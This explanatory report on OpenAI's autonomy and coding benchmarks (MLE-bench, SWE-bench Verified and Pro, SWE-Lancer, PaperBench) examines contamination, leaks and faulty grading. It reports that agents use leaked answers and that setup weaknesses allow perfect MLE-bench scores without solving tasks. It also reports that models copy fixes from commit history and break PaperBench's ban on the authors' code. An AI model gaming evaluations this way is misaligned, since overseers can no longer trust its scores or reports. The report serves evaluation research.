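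### Testing on private code

Because the code is private, a model cannot have learned the answers from the public internet. Contamination is still possible if OpenAI trains its models on its own repositories, which it might do to make them more useful to its staff. In its descriptions of the tests, the company does not say whether it keeps these tasks out of its training data.

OpenAI ran the test without web browsing because it worried that its internal code could leak onto the internet. The agent therefore could not look up the documentation for a public software library, as an engineer would, so its scores may be somewhat low.

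Because the tasks are private, nobody outside OpenAI can inspect them or run them again. Outsiders cannot judge whether the pull requests are typical of the company's work or mostly small repairs. They also cannot give o3-mini a working bash tool to see how it would have scored, or check the estimate that the grading errors lowered earlier models' scores by 1 to 5 points. When OpenAI found faults in SWE-Lancer, its test of freelance software jobs, it put a corrected version on GitHub in July 2025, so other researchers could see the new tasks and repeat the measurements. For OpenAI PRs, they have to rely on the company's statements that a problem existed and that it was small. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing both of the faults discussed here, but readers cannot find any that it missed.

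### Tasks that someone else has specified

Of all the autonomy tests, OpenAI PRs looks most like the beta framework's example of a High-level task, which was also an internal pull request. The two differ greatly, however, because in the test an employee has already decided that the change is worth making, worked out roughly what it involves and shown that it can be done. Another person has then turned the change into a written description with a definite right answer, so the agent only has to carry it out.

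Turning pull requests into test tasks also limits the kinds of work that can be tested, because each task needs an outcome that a unit test can check. The method suits new functions and repairs much better than experiments whose results nobody knows in advance. Unit tests also don't measure whether the code is easy to read or whether colleagues would want to maintain it, so an agent could pass every test with a change that a reviewer would reject.

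This limits what a high score would show about the pace of AI research. Suppose well-specified changes take up 60% of a research engineer's time. If a model made them all instantly and perfectly, the engineer would finish projects 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40% of the work would take as long as before. In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR was concerned with AI that makes researchers more than ten times as fast. Even a tenfold speedup would require a model to do at least 90% of the engineer's work, probably including much of the choosing and planning.

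OpenAI-Proof Q&A, another internal OpenAI test, provides less of this help. A model receives code and records from 20 real problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day, and it has to work out what went wrong without being told what to change. As of March 2026, the best score was 8.33%.

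## Machine learning competitions as a test (MLE-bench)

MLE-bench measures how often an AI agent can win a medal in past machine learning competitions. The competitions come from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset and prediction problem. The agent gets data, a goal and a way of measuring success, and it chooses the method itself, whereas in OpenAI's pull-request tests a person had already decided what to change. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) proposed the test in *MLE-bench* as a measure of model autonomy under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI published the code, and many other research groups have since run the test.

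### How a competition becomes an offline test

Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions. They dropped those in the site's less carefully vetted community section and screened the other 586 by hand for clear problems that resemble modern engineering work and can be graded by a computer. They kept 75, which had offered about $1.9 million in prizes. They rated 22 of these as low complexity, meaning that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding model training time. They rated 38 as medium (two to ten hours) and 15 as high (more than ten hours).

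Kaggle often keeps the answers to a competition's test set secret after the competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues split the public training data again, usually moving 10% of it into a new test set and hiding the answers. They checked that Kaggle's example submission scored about the same on the old and new test sets. The competition on New York taxi fares had 55 million training rows but only 9,914 test rows, so they moved 9,914 rows instead of 10%. For a competition on lung disease, they kept each patient's data in a single set so that a model could not do well by recognizing a patient it had already seen.

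The agent has 24 hours on a machine with one graphics chip (GPU). It must hand in a file with a prediction for every test item. It can check the file's format as often as it likes but never sees its score. The predictions must come from a separate model, not the agent's own knowledge, and the agent may not look at other people's solutions. A plagiarism detector compares the agent's code with the top 50 public notebooks for that competition, and more than 60% similarity disqualifies the attempt.

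### From a raw score to a medal

The grading code calculates the competition's own metric and finds where the result would have placed on the final human leaderboard. The medal cutoffs follow Kaggle's rules, which depend on how many teams took part:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 teams |
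| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 teams |

One of the low-complexity competitions asks whether an aerial photo shows a cactus. Kaggle provided 17,500 labeled photos for training and 4,000 for testing, about 19% of the total. MLE-bench splits the 17,500 in the same ratio, which gives a new test set of roughly 3,300 photos. The agent's model assigns each test photo a probability of showing a cactus. The metric, AUC, is the chance that a random photo with a cactus gets a higher probability than a random photo without one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1.

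*MLE-World* (2026) calculates that a submission scoring 0.99996, with about 4 in every 100,000 pairs in the wrong order, ranks at the 87.7th percentile of the human teams. It wins no medal because 150 teams had a perfect score. These figures imply a field of about 1,200 teams, with gold for the top 12, silver for the top 60 and bronze for the top 120. Teams with perfect scores fill all of those places, so the cutoff for every medal is a score of exactly 1, which wins gold.

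The main result of MLE-bench is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. This makes competitions with different metrics comparable, but it doesn't count any progress below bronze. It can also favor an erratic agent over a dependable one. In an experiment on 17 competitions, *MLE-World* found that one method won gold twice as often as another (11.8% against 5.9%), but produced valid submissions less often (78.4% against 96.1%) and ranked 10.4 percentile points lower on average.

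### The results of 2024

In the original experiments, o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of competitions. It used AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle that generates many candidate programs and keeps improving the promising ones. With the same scaffold, GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7.6% and Llama 3.1 in 3.0%. These scores are now far out of date.

The scaffold mattered as much as the model. With two general-purpose scaffolds, GPT-4o's medal rates were only 4.4% and 0.8%. This was partly because the agents often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, although they had been told to use the full 24 hours. Even o1-preview failed to produce a valid submission in about 17% of attempts, despite having a tool to check the format.

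Chan and colleagues also varied the conditions:

- **Attempts.** With eight attempts at each competition, o1-preview's medal rate doubled to 34.1%. GPT-4o needed six attempts to match what o1-preview did with one.
- **Time.** With 100 hours in place of 24, GPT-4o went from 8.7% to 11.8%. It sometimes lost medals along the way, because AIDE had an imperfect method of choosing its best attempt.
- **Hardware.** GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of competitions with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, which are differences within the margin of error. In the logs that Chan and colleagues read, it never tried to use the second GPU.

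Repeated attempts helped o1-preview less than its single-attempt score would suggest. If it had had the same 16.9% chance of a medal in every competition, eight independent attempts would have won one in about 77% of them. It actually won medals in 34.1%, because its successes were concentrated in certain competitions and it failed all eight attempts at most of the others. OpenAI reported a similar result in January 2025, when o1-preview won medals in 37% of competitions with ten attempts at each, more than 10% ahead of o3-mini. Like other pass@k scores, the 34.1% and 37% figures depend on having a way to pick out the best attempt.

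### Whether the models already knew the answers

Contamination is a particular risk because people have published solutions to many Kaggle competitions. To check for it, Chan and colleagues measured how well GPT-4o's base model could predict the text of each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, where winners usually explain their approach. GPT-4o did no better on the competitions whose text it predicted well. Chan and colleagues then rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove the competitions' names and any mention of Kaggle. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of competitions with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones.

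This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o was not simply reciting solutions, but the rewritten descriptions did little to disguise the competitions. The example that Chan and colleagues print, from a chemistry competition, still gives "scalar_coupling_constant" as the value to predict and lists the original data files, which could be enough for a model to recognize the problem. They tested only GPT-4o in this way and did not claim that the result would hold for later models, which have had two more years of public discussion to learn from.

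### The 30-competition version

OpenAI left MLE-bench out of the April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini and does not appear to have said why. By December 2025 the company was using MLE-bench-30, a set of 30 competitions that it describes as the most interesting and diverse of those under 50 gigabytes and ten hours. OpenAI does not explain what the ten hours measure. If they refer to the original estimates of an engineer's working time, the set excludes all 15 high-complexity competitions.

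The amount of computing required is a plausible reason for the smaller set, and perhaps for the gap in April. One run of all 75 competitions takes up to 1,800 GPU hours. With o1-preview, a run also used more than 140 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

In the December card, GPT-5.2-Codex scored lower on MLE-bench-30 than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but higher than the thinking version of GPT-5. It beat both Codex-Max and GPT-5.2 Thinking at replicating research papers. The drop from Codex-Max on MLE-bench-30 may mean little, because each of the 30 competitions is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model wins medals about half the time, chance alone would typically move the score from a single run by about 9 points.

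### Scores in 2026

The highest known scores of 2026 come from outside OpenAI. Developers submitted some to the public leaderboard in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* repository, and others appear in papers such as *Pro² Agent* (2026) and *ScienceFlow* (2026). The table covers results on all 75 competitions.

| System | Any medal | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Disarray | 77.8% | 24 hours; marked for known leakage |
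| *Pro² Agent* | 76.0% | 48 hours, one run |
| *ScienceFlow* | 72.0% | best of three runs |
| LoongFlow | 62.7% | 24 hours; marked for known leakage |
| PiEvolve | 61.3% | 24 hours |
| MLEvolve | 61.3% | 12 hours |

The ranking is approximate because the systems used different models, hardware and time limits. The leaderboard entries date from February 2026 or earlier, so newer models might well do better. Even the lowest score in the ranking is more than three times o1-preview's.

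Small models have improved too. *MLExpert* (2026) reports that Nex-N2.5-mini, from a class of models that use about 3 billion of their 35 billion parameters at a time, won medals in 47% of attempts at the 22 low-complexity competitions. In 2024, o1-preview won medals in 34% of its attempts at the same competitions. The comparison is not quite fair, because the small model had a much more powerful GPU, though it had only 12 hours.

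Better models seem to explain more of the rise than better scaffolds do. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared a plain coding environment, used in a single long session, with four elaborate scaffolds on 30 MLE-bench competitions. For each frontier model, none of the scaffolds outperformed the plain setup when given the same hardware and time. Letting the model inspect the data and run code itself helped most. The plain agent was also fairly good at picking its best submissions. On 14 competitions, the submissions it chose won medals 55.7% of the time, compared with the 60.4% it would have achieved by choosing with access to the hidden answers.

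### Leaks and faulty competitions

OpenAI lists problems with 11 of the 75 competitions. In three, the best human score is barely above the median, so a medal depends on tiny differences. Others have missing data or a faulty split between training and test data. In a speech recognition competition, for instance, the new test set includes speakers who also appear in the training data.

Four of the competitions leak their answers. In one, the agent must predict whether people who requested a free pizza online received one, but the data include the giver's username, which reveals the outcome. An agent can use this field without meaning to cheat, since the task involves finding informative columns. OpenAI postponed the repairs to a second version of the benchmark to avoid invalidating existing leaderboard entries. Until then, it marks entries whose developers say their agent uses leaked answers,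 so the marking depends on developers' honesty.

The four known leaks cannot explain Disarray's 16.4-point lead over the best unmarked entries, because four competitions are worth only 5.3 percentage points. Either Disarray is a stronger system, which is possible since it combines four models, or it benefits from something OpenAI has not listed.

Agents can also find help outside the data. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that some systems search the web as they work and could find the winners' explanations of their solutions. Others use collections of Kaggle solutions, and their developers don't say whether they removed solutions to the competitions in the test. The leaderboard's maintainers have since paused new submissions over such concerns.

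Knowledge of this kind can raise scores substantially. Jin and colleagues gave an agent lessons from the winning solutions to 148 other competitions, chosen so that none could depend on the 12 it would attempt, and its normalized score more than doubled. An agent would presumably gain even more from reading the winning solution to the competition it was attempting. Practice on the test itself can also help. In *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026), a system won medals in 40.9% of the low-complexity competitions on a single pass from scratch and in 77.3% after several rounds of accumulating lessons. Jin and colleagues do not count learning across tasks as leakage in itself, because engineers also learn from experience, but they warn that it becomes a problem when lessons come from a competition that built on the one being tested.

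An audit, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), found that weaknesses in the benchmark's setup would let an agent get a perfect score in 74 of the 75 competitions without solving them. This does not show that any leaderboard entry exploited those weaknesses, but it makes a high score hard to trust unless someone has examined how the agent got it.

### How close the test is to saturation

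The full benchmark is not saturated. *Pro² Agent* won no medal in 18 of the 75 competitions, and the best unmarked leaderboard entries missed medals in nearly 40%. Most of the room for improvement is in the harder competitions. MLEvolve, for example, won medals in 80.3% of attempts at the low-complexity competitions but only 42.2% at the high-complexity ones. Scores on the low-complexity set are close to their practical maximum. Disarray reached 90.9% there, and the last few medals depend partly on luck in competitions such as the cactus one.

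The faults may make the test unreliable before scores approach the maximum. The 11 competitions with known problems make up 14.7% of the benchmark, which happens to equal the gap between *Pro² Agent* and the best unmarked entries, so a corrected version could change the order of the leading systems.

### What a medal measures

A medal shows that an agent can build a good predictive model when somebody else has chosen the problem, cleaned the data and set the metric. Chan and colleagues acknowledged this limit, noting that in real AI research, working out the dataset and the metric is often part of the problem. *FML-bench* (2025) argues that the emphasis on data pipelines, running experiments and formatting submissions may draw attention away from understanding machine learning itself. That seems a little harsh, since an agent that does all of these well still needs a good model to win a medal,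 and engineers spend much of their day on such tasks.

The medals are also a less direct comparison with people than they seem. Human teams often had weeks or months, and only nine people had each won medals in 75 different competitions when Chan and colleagues checked in October 2024. But the agents have newer methods and software than the original competitors did. In the 2024 experiments, the models won medals in competitions that ended between 2013 and 2022 and struggled with later ones. So some of their apparent skill comes from progress that people had already made.

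Chan and colleagues believed that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench could probably carry out many open-ended machine learning tasks. Agents now win medals in about three-quarters of the competitions under favorable conditions, yet OpenAI placed its GPT-5.6 models below High for AI self-improvement in 2026. The belief may be right about tasks with a clear score to improve, but it is harder to defend for research in which nobody has yet decided what to measure, which MLE-bench does not include.

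## Real software jobs as a test (SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Lancer)

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Lancer measure whether a model can do software work that people needed done. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are bug reports and feature requests from public software projects, while those in SWE-Lancer are freelance jobs, each with the price the client paid. In both, the model has to make a particular change to an existing program, as in OpenAI's pull-request tests, rather than push a score as high as possible, as in a Kaggle competition. Unlike the pull-request tests, SWE-bench Verified and part of SWE-Lancer are public.

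### How a GitHub issue becomes a task

The original SWE-bench, which academic researchers released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a GitHub issue, which is a post that reports a bug or asks for a change, with the pull request that resolved it. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and it edits the files without seeing the tests that will grade it. Some of these tests fail before the fix and pass after it. Others pass both before and after, and they check that the agent has not broken anything else. The edited code has to pass all of them.

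Developers write such tests to confirm their own fix, not to judge other solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. The issue was that a function ignored its "copy" setting, but the test required the function to warn that the setting would be removed, in the exact words the developers had agreed on while discussing their pull request. An agent that made the setting work would have solved the reported problem but failed the task.

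To remove tasks like this one, OpenAI worked with the creators of SWE-bench and had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them saw a serious flaw in the description or the tests. This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. OpenAI used 500 of these for SWE-bench Verified.

GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. Part of the rise came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of the same estimated difficulty. This suggests the screening removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

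Most of the remaining tasks are short. The developers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 tasks and more than an hour for only 45. In a sample that METR (2026) examined, the human-written fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average.

OpenAI uses a fixed set of 477 of the 500 tasks, the ones it has validated on its own systems. The research organization Epoch AI describes such exclusions as fairly common in *SWE-bench Verified*, its page on how it runs the test. Epoch uses 484 tasks, and Anthropic used 489 for one model before it got all 500 to work. The 23 tasks OpenAI leaves out cannot change a score much. A model that solves 71% of the 477 would score between 68% and 72% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

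### The scaffold behind o3-mini's Medium rating

OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified as one of several tests for the Medium level of model autonomy, which included well-specified coding tasks. In January 2025, OpenAI cited o3-mini's performance on this test as the reason for raising the model to Medium.

The evidence was that o3-mini scored 61% with OpenAI's internal tools and 39% with Agentless, an open-source scaffold that leads the model through a fixed procedure. The gap is about 105 tasks, too many to be explained mostly by the slight difference between the two versions of the model.

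OpenAI's way of counting also favored Agentless. Of the model's five tries at each task, OpenAI averaged only those that produced a usable change to the code. If four tries produced nothing and the fifth was correct, the model got full credit for the task, not one-fifth. With the internal tools, OpenAI averaged over four tries, and it noted that failed tries made little difference there. The internal tools' advantage over Agentless may therefore have been more than 22 points.

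The older o1 scored 48% with Agentless, the only scaffold that OpenAI had used for both models. That was better than o3-mini's score, though OpenAI had rated o1 Low and now rated o3-mini Medium. With the newer, better tools, o1 might well have qualified for Medium too, as Zvi Mowshowitz had suspected when he read o1's system card. If one of the two ratings was mistaken, it was more likely o1's, because OpenAI had not reported a score for o1 with those tools. The mistake would not have affected o1's release, since OpenAI could deploy models at either level.

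OpenAI already knew that scaffolds could change scores this much. In 2024 it noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of tasks, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold to 28.3% with a later one.

In April 2025, a version of o3 that had not been trained to refuse requests scored 71%. In August, OpenAI announced a score of 74.9% for GPT-5. It got that score with the model's default verbosity setting, while the system card used the maximum, and OpenAI warned that changing the verbosity could affect the score.

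### Freelance jobs and what they paid

By then OpenAI had also built a test from paid work. *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of more than 1,400 jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Clients had paid a total of $1 million for them, at prices from $50 for a bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature. OpenAI's system cards report results on the public part of the set, SWE-Lancer Diamond.

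In the coding tasks, the model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, much as in SWE-bench. For the grading, however, professional engineers wrote end-to-end tests by hand, and each set went through three independent reviews. The tests use Playwright, a tool that operates a web browser the way a person would. If a client complained that a payment form accepts negative amounts, for example, a test would open the form, type −5, press the button and check that an error message appears. The result would not depend on how the model had organized its code or named its functions. This avoids much of the trouble in the scikit-learn example, although a browser test can still depend on a button having a particular label.

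In the management tasks, the model reads several proposed solutions from the original discussion of a problem and picks the best one. Its answer counts as correct if it matches the choice of the manager the client hired. This standard is debatable, because a manager can choose badly or have to decide between two equally good proposals. A model that picks at random from four proposals will also be right a quarter of the time, and it will be credited with the full price of the job for each correct pick.

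OpenAI reports the share of tasks solved and the money the model would have earned. The two can differ widely because earnings depend heavily on a few expensive tasks. One $32,000 job is worth as much as 640 bug fixes at $50 each. Prices give some indication of difficulty, because clients usually have to offer more for harder work, but an urgent job may also pay well.

The beta framework gave completing a paid job on a freelance site as an example of resource acquisition. SWE-Lancer resembles that example, except that the model doesn't have to find a client, persuade the client to hire it or collect the money. In April 2025 OpenAI listed SWE-Lancer among its tests of AI self-improvement, although repairing web applications has more to do with earning money than with AI research.

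When Miserendino and colleagues introduced the test in February 2025, the best models could not solve most of the tasks. McKay reports in *OpenAI's New Benchmark Tests AI Models Against Real-World Software Engineering Tasks* that they earned only a fraction of the available money. On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released a corrected version that fixed several problems that had affected earnings. It also removed the need for an internet connection while the model's code was running, which had been a major cause of variation between runs. OpenAI then replaced the SWE-Lancer results in its April system card for o3 and o4-mini. Scores from before the update are not comparable with later ones.

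### o3's accuracy and its earnings

In the updated results, the launch version of o3, which had no web access, earned $86,100 of a possible $453,800, or 19%. OpenAI also tested a version that could browse and had not been trained to refuse requests. This version solved 55% of the coding tasks, the best result at the time, but earned only $76,250, or 17%. The 55% and 19% figures therefore describe different versions of o3.

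Even the 55% and the 17%, which do describe the same version, are hard to reconcile. The $453,800 covers both coding and management tasks, and OpenAI does not say in its commentary how the money divides between them. If half of it, about $227,000, was for coding, and all of the $76,250 came from coding tasks, then the model earned 34% of the coding money by solving 55% of the tasks. This is plausible if it mostly solved the cheaper jobs. But it would also mean that o3 earned nothing from management because it never picked the right proposal, which is hard to believe. Any money it did earn from management would leave less from coding, so the coding jobs it solved would have to be even cheaper. It is also possible that one of the figures covers only part of the test, or that OpenAI missed a number when it revised the card.

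The launch version earned $9,850 more than the browsing version but did not beat it on the coding tasks. One or two high-paying jobs or better results on the management tasks could explain the difference.

The smaller o4-mini scored poorly on the management tasks because it did not submit its choices in the required format. OpenAI expected more elicitation to help. As with o3-mini's tool calls, the low score is probably a poor measure of how well the model could judge a proposal.

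The jobs came from an open-source project's public discussions, so a model with web access might have found the solutions. OpenAI read the attempts and saw no sign that its models had searched for the solutions.

All these results are now well over a year old and are a poor guide to what a model could earn in late 2026.

### Saturation, contamination and faulty grading

A developer can have three quite different reasons to retire a test, and each calls for a different remedy.

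| Problem | Effect on scores | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation: the tasks are too easy for current models | Scores are accurate but no longer separate the models | Write harder tasks |
| Contamination: models have seen the answers or can look them up | Scores are too high | Write new tasks, keep them private and block access to the answers |
| Faulty grading: tests reject good work or accept bad work | Scores are too low if the tests are too strict, and too high if they are too lax | Repair or remove the faulty tasks |

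OpenAI's interview coding questions were a simple case of saturation. For a test of dangerous capability, overly strict grading is worse than contamination, because it makes a model look safer than it is. Contamination usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which may lead a company to adopt safeguards it does not need yet.

Two of these problems can also hide each other. If faulty tasks hold scores down, as they may have done in the multiple-choice interview questions, a saturated test will seem to have room for higher scores. If the models then memorize the answers to the faulty tasks, scores will rise again, and people may mistake this for progress.

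### The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

Something like this seems to have happened to SWE-bench Verified. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or person.

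In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details of the solution that the agent could not have known. One task was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code, read the type labels in Python programs. The tests tried to load a function named "get_annotation", which was not in the task description, so every solution without a function of that name failed. In 26 tasks, the tests checked for work that was not in the description. For example, a pull request in SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three bugs in the same function. The agent received a description of only one, but the tests covered all three. The other 7 tasks had miscellaneous faults.

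The 59.4% applies only to a set of tasks that OpenAI chose because o3 struggled on them. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, which is still well above the 5–10% that Epoch AI had estimated in an earlier review. Epoch called the error rate relatively low at the time, but now labels the test "Flawed".

It is a little surprising that so many faulty tasks passed the 2024 screening, since an objection from one of three reviewers was enough to remove a task. The 2026 reviewers probably had an easier job because they could concentrate on tasks that a strong model kept failing.

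OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. o3 solved them consistently, so their tests accept at least some correct solutions, but they could be too lax. METR's results suggest that passing the tests is often not enough. METR had four active maintainers, who decide what code goes into a project, review solutions that had passed the automatic grading. The review covered three projects and 95 of the 500 issues, and METR reported that the maintainers would not merge many of the solutions. Maintainers also reject code for poor style, so a rejection does not prove that the fix failed, though an engineer's job isn't finished until colleagues accept the change.

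### Models that remembered the fixes

If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, the highest score a model could earn honestly would be 83.6%, and the 80.9% of early 2026 would be close to saturation. But in April 2026 Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, said in the online discussion *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that an Anthropic model had the top score, 93.9%, and that the test was saturated. A model with that score fails only about 30 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 that OpenAI considered impossible or nearly impossible.

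OpenAI's reviewers may have been too pessimistic, since a strong model might notice the other two faults in the SymPy function and fix them without being asked. The other explanation is contamination, and OpenAI found direct evidence of it in models current at the time.

The first signs came from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task, from the website-building framework Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue did not specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

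OpenAI then checked for contamination more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the description, the human fix and the tests for each task, and had it prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced one task's description and the correct change, down to the line numbers, from a prompt that contained little more than the task's ID. Because GPT-5's prompts could have revealed the answers, OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for leaks.

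This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks during training, but it does not show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI reported that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but it did not estimate the size of the effect. It had warned that this could happen when it released the test in 2024, because the tasks came from public code that developers commonly use for training.

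The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might also have had a strategic motive, because a contaminated test can make its rivals' models look better than they are, especially open-source ones. OpenAI does have an interest in which tests people trust. But it included its own model among the contaminated ones, and anybody can check its examples against the public tasks, so the case for retiring the test does not depend on OpenAI's motives.

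OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. The test had lost its original purpose in the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, when OpenAI abolished the Medium level that it had used the test to identify. Even a legitimate perfect score would not have shown that a model had reached High, because that rating required evidence of more open-ended research ability. OpenAI described the tasks in SWE-bench Verified as much simpler than the work of a competent research assistant.

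### SWE-bench Pro lasts five months

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The data company Scale AI had introduced this test, which has more varied and difficult tasks, in September 2025. Its paper *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) described the test's code as new to the models. OpenAI's own check seemed to support the choice. It found some contamination, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

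In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher then made the final decision on each, finding 200 broken, or 27.4% of all the public tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same detail, so neither count includes faults that the filter missed.

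Many of the faults were familiar, such as tests that require unstated details and descriptions that leave out what the tests check. Others were misleading descriptions and tests so lax that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers considered lax tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. The difference matters because lax tests raise scores. If the engineers were right, about 25% of the tasks had faults that would normally make a correct solution fail, so the highest legitimate score would be about 75%. The best models scored 80.3%, so they passed some tasks they should not have been able to pass from the description alone.

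According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that models copied fixes from the project's commit history, the record of every change to the code. Better test software can prevent this copying. When Epoch runs SWE-bench Verified, for example, it deletes all commit history after the date of the issue and blocks network access.

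OpenAI traced the recurring faults to the source of the tasks. Developers write issues and pull requests for each other and can ask what was meant, and they write the accompanying tests for one particular solution. Collecting this material automatically is an easy way to produce many tasks, but they may not be fair. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. It also wants more tests that their creators keep private.

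### How SWE-Lancer left the system cards

OpenAI also dropped SWE-Lancer, even though professional engineers had written its tests by hand, much as OpenAI now recommends. The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 still includes SWE-Lancer, but only its coding tasks. The highest score there belongs to ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and use a computer. In the contents list of the GPT-5.5 card, published in April 2026, the section on AI self-improvement begins with Monorepo-Bench, MLE-bench and an internal test of debugging research. OpenAI therefore seems to have removed SWE-Lancer during those eight months, apparently without announcing the decision or giving a reason.

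No published audit would justify retiring SWE-Lancer for faulty grading, and OpenAI had fixed the known problems in July 2025. Contamination was a growing risk because the Diamond tasks had been public since February 2025. The most likely reason for retiring the test may be that it did not fit the category. After April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether a model could speed up AI research, and debugging research experiments is much better evidence of that than repairing a client's website.

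## Replicating research papers from scratch (PaperBench)

PaperBench measures how much of a published machine learning paper an AI agent can replicate without the authors' code. The agent has to understand the paper, write the software, run the experiments and get results that agree with the published ones. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) estimated in *PaperBench* that a human expert needs at least several days for each paper, far longer than it takes to answer an interview question or fix a typical bug. OpenAI released the test in April 2025 as a possible measure of model autonomy, but began reporting it under AI self-improvement that same month.

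### From a paper to a finished submission

The 20 papers were selected as Spotlight or Oral papers at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They cover 12 topics, including reinforcement learning and language models. Starace and colleagues excluded pure theory, papers that required collecting data from people, and papers that depended on closed models such as GPT-4. They also excluded any experiment that needed more than one machine. This made the test practical to run, but it left out large-scale training, a big part of research at a company like OpenAI.

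The agent receives the paper, some clarifications from one of its authors, and a computer with a GPU and internet access. A trial then has three stages:

1. The agent writes a repository from scratch, including a single script that runs all the experiments.
2. The testers copy the repository to a fresh machine and run the script.
3. A judge compares the code and the results with a rubric, a detailed list of requirements that the agent has not seen.

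The second stage exists because the agent can see the paper's results and could copy them into a file. Rerunning the code shows which results it produces and which were already in the repository.

The agent may browse the web but may not use the authors' code or anyone else's replication. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden URLs and reviewed the matches by hand. They found violations in 10 of 646 runs and scored those runs as zero.

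### How the rubric produces a score

A rubric is a tree whose top requirement is that the agent has replicated the paper's main contributions. This requirement divides into broad parts, such as implementing the method and running each experiment, and these divide again until each item is small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes. For example, one item in the rubric for a reinforcement learning paper requires the code to sort each reward into one of 32 bins.

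The judge marks only these smallest items, each as pass or fail. Every item and branch is weighted by its importance relative to its neighbors. A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly beneath it, and the same calculation repeats at each level up to the top.

Suppose a rubric has two branches, one for the method with a weight of 3 and one for the results with a weight of 1. The method branch has three equally important items, and the agent satisfies two of them. The results branch has five items, and the agent satisfies none. The score is

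(3 × 2/3 + 1 × 0) / (3 + 1) = 50%

The agent has satisfied only two of the eight items (25%) and replicated none of the results, but it scores 50% because the method is weighted more heavily.

Starace and colleagues wanted scores to rise gradually as agents improved, so they gave credit for intermediate steps. In contrast, an almost correct change scores zero in the pull-request tests, as does an entry just below bronze in MLE-bench. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 items of three types.

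| Type of item | What earns the credit | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Code development | The code appears to implement something correctly | 3,674 |
| Execution | The script has run a particular step successfully | 4,076 |
| Result match | The output agrees with a particular finding in the paper | 566 |

Two research engineers drafted each rubric and then revised it with one of the paper's authors, which took many tens of hours. The authors' involvement is a major strength of PaperBench because an author can say which details matter and clarify anything the paper leaves out. In SWE-bench, by contrast, many tests check for details that the agent could not have known.

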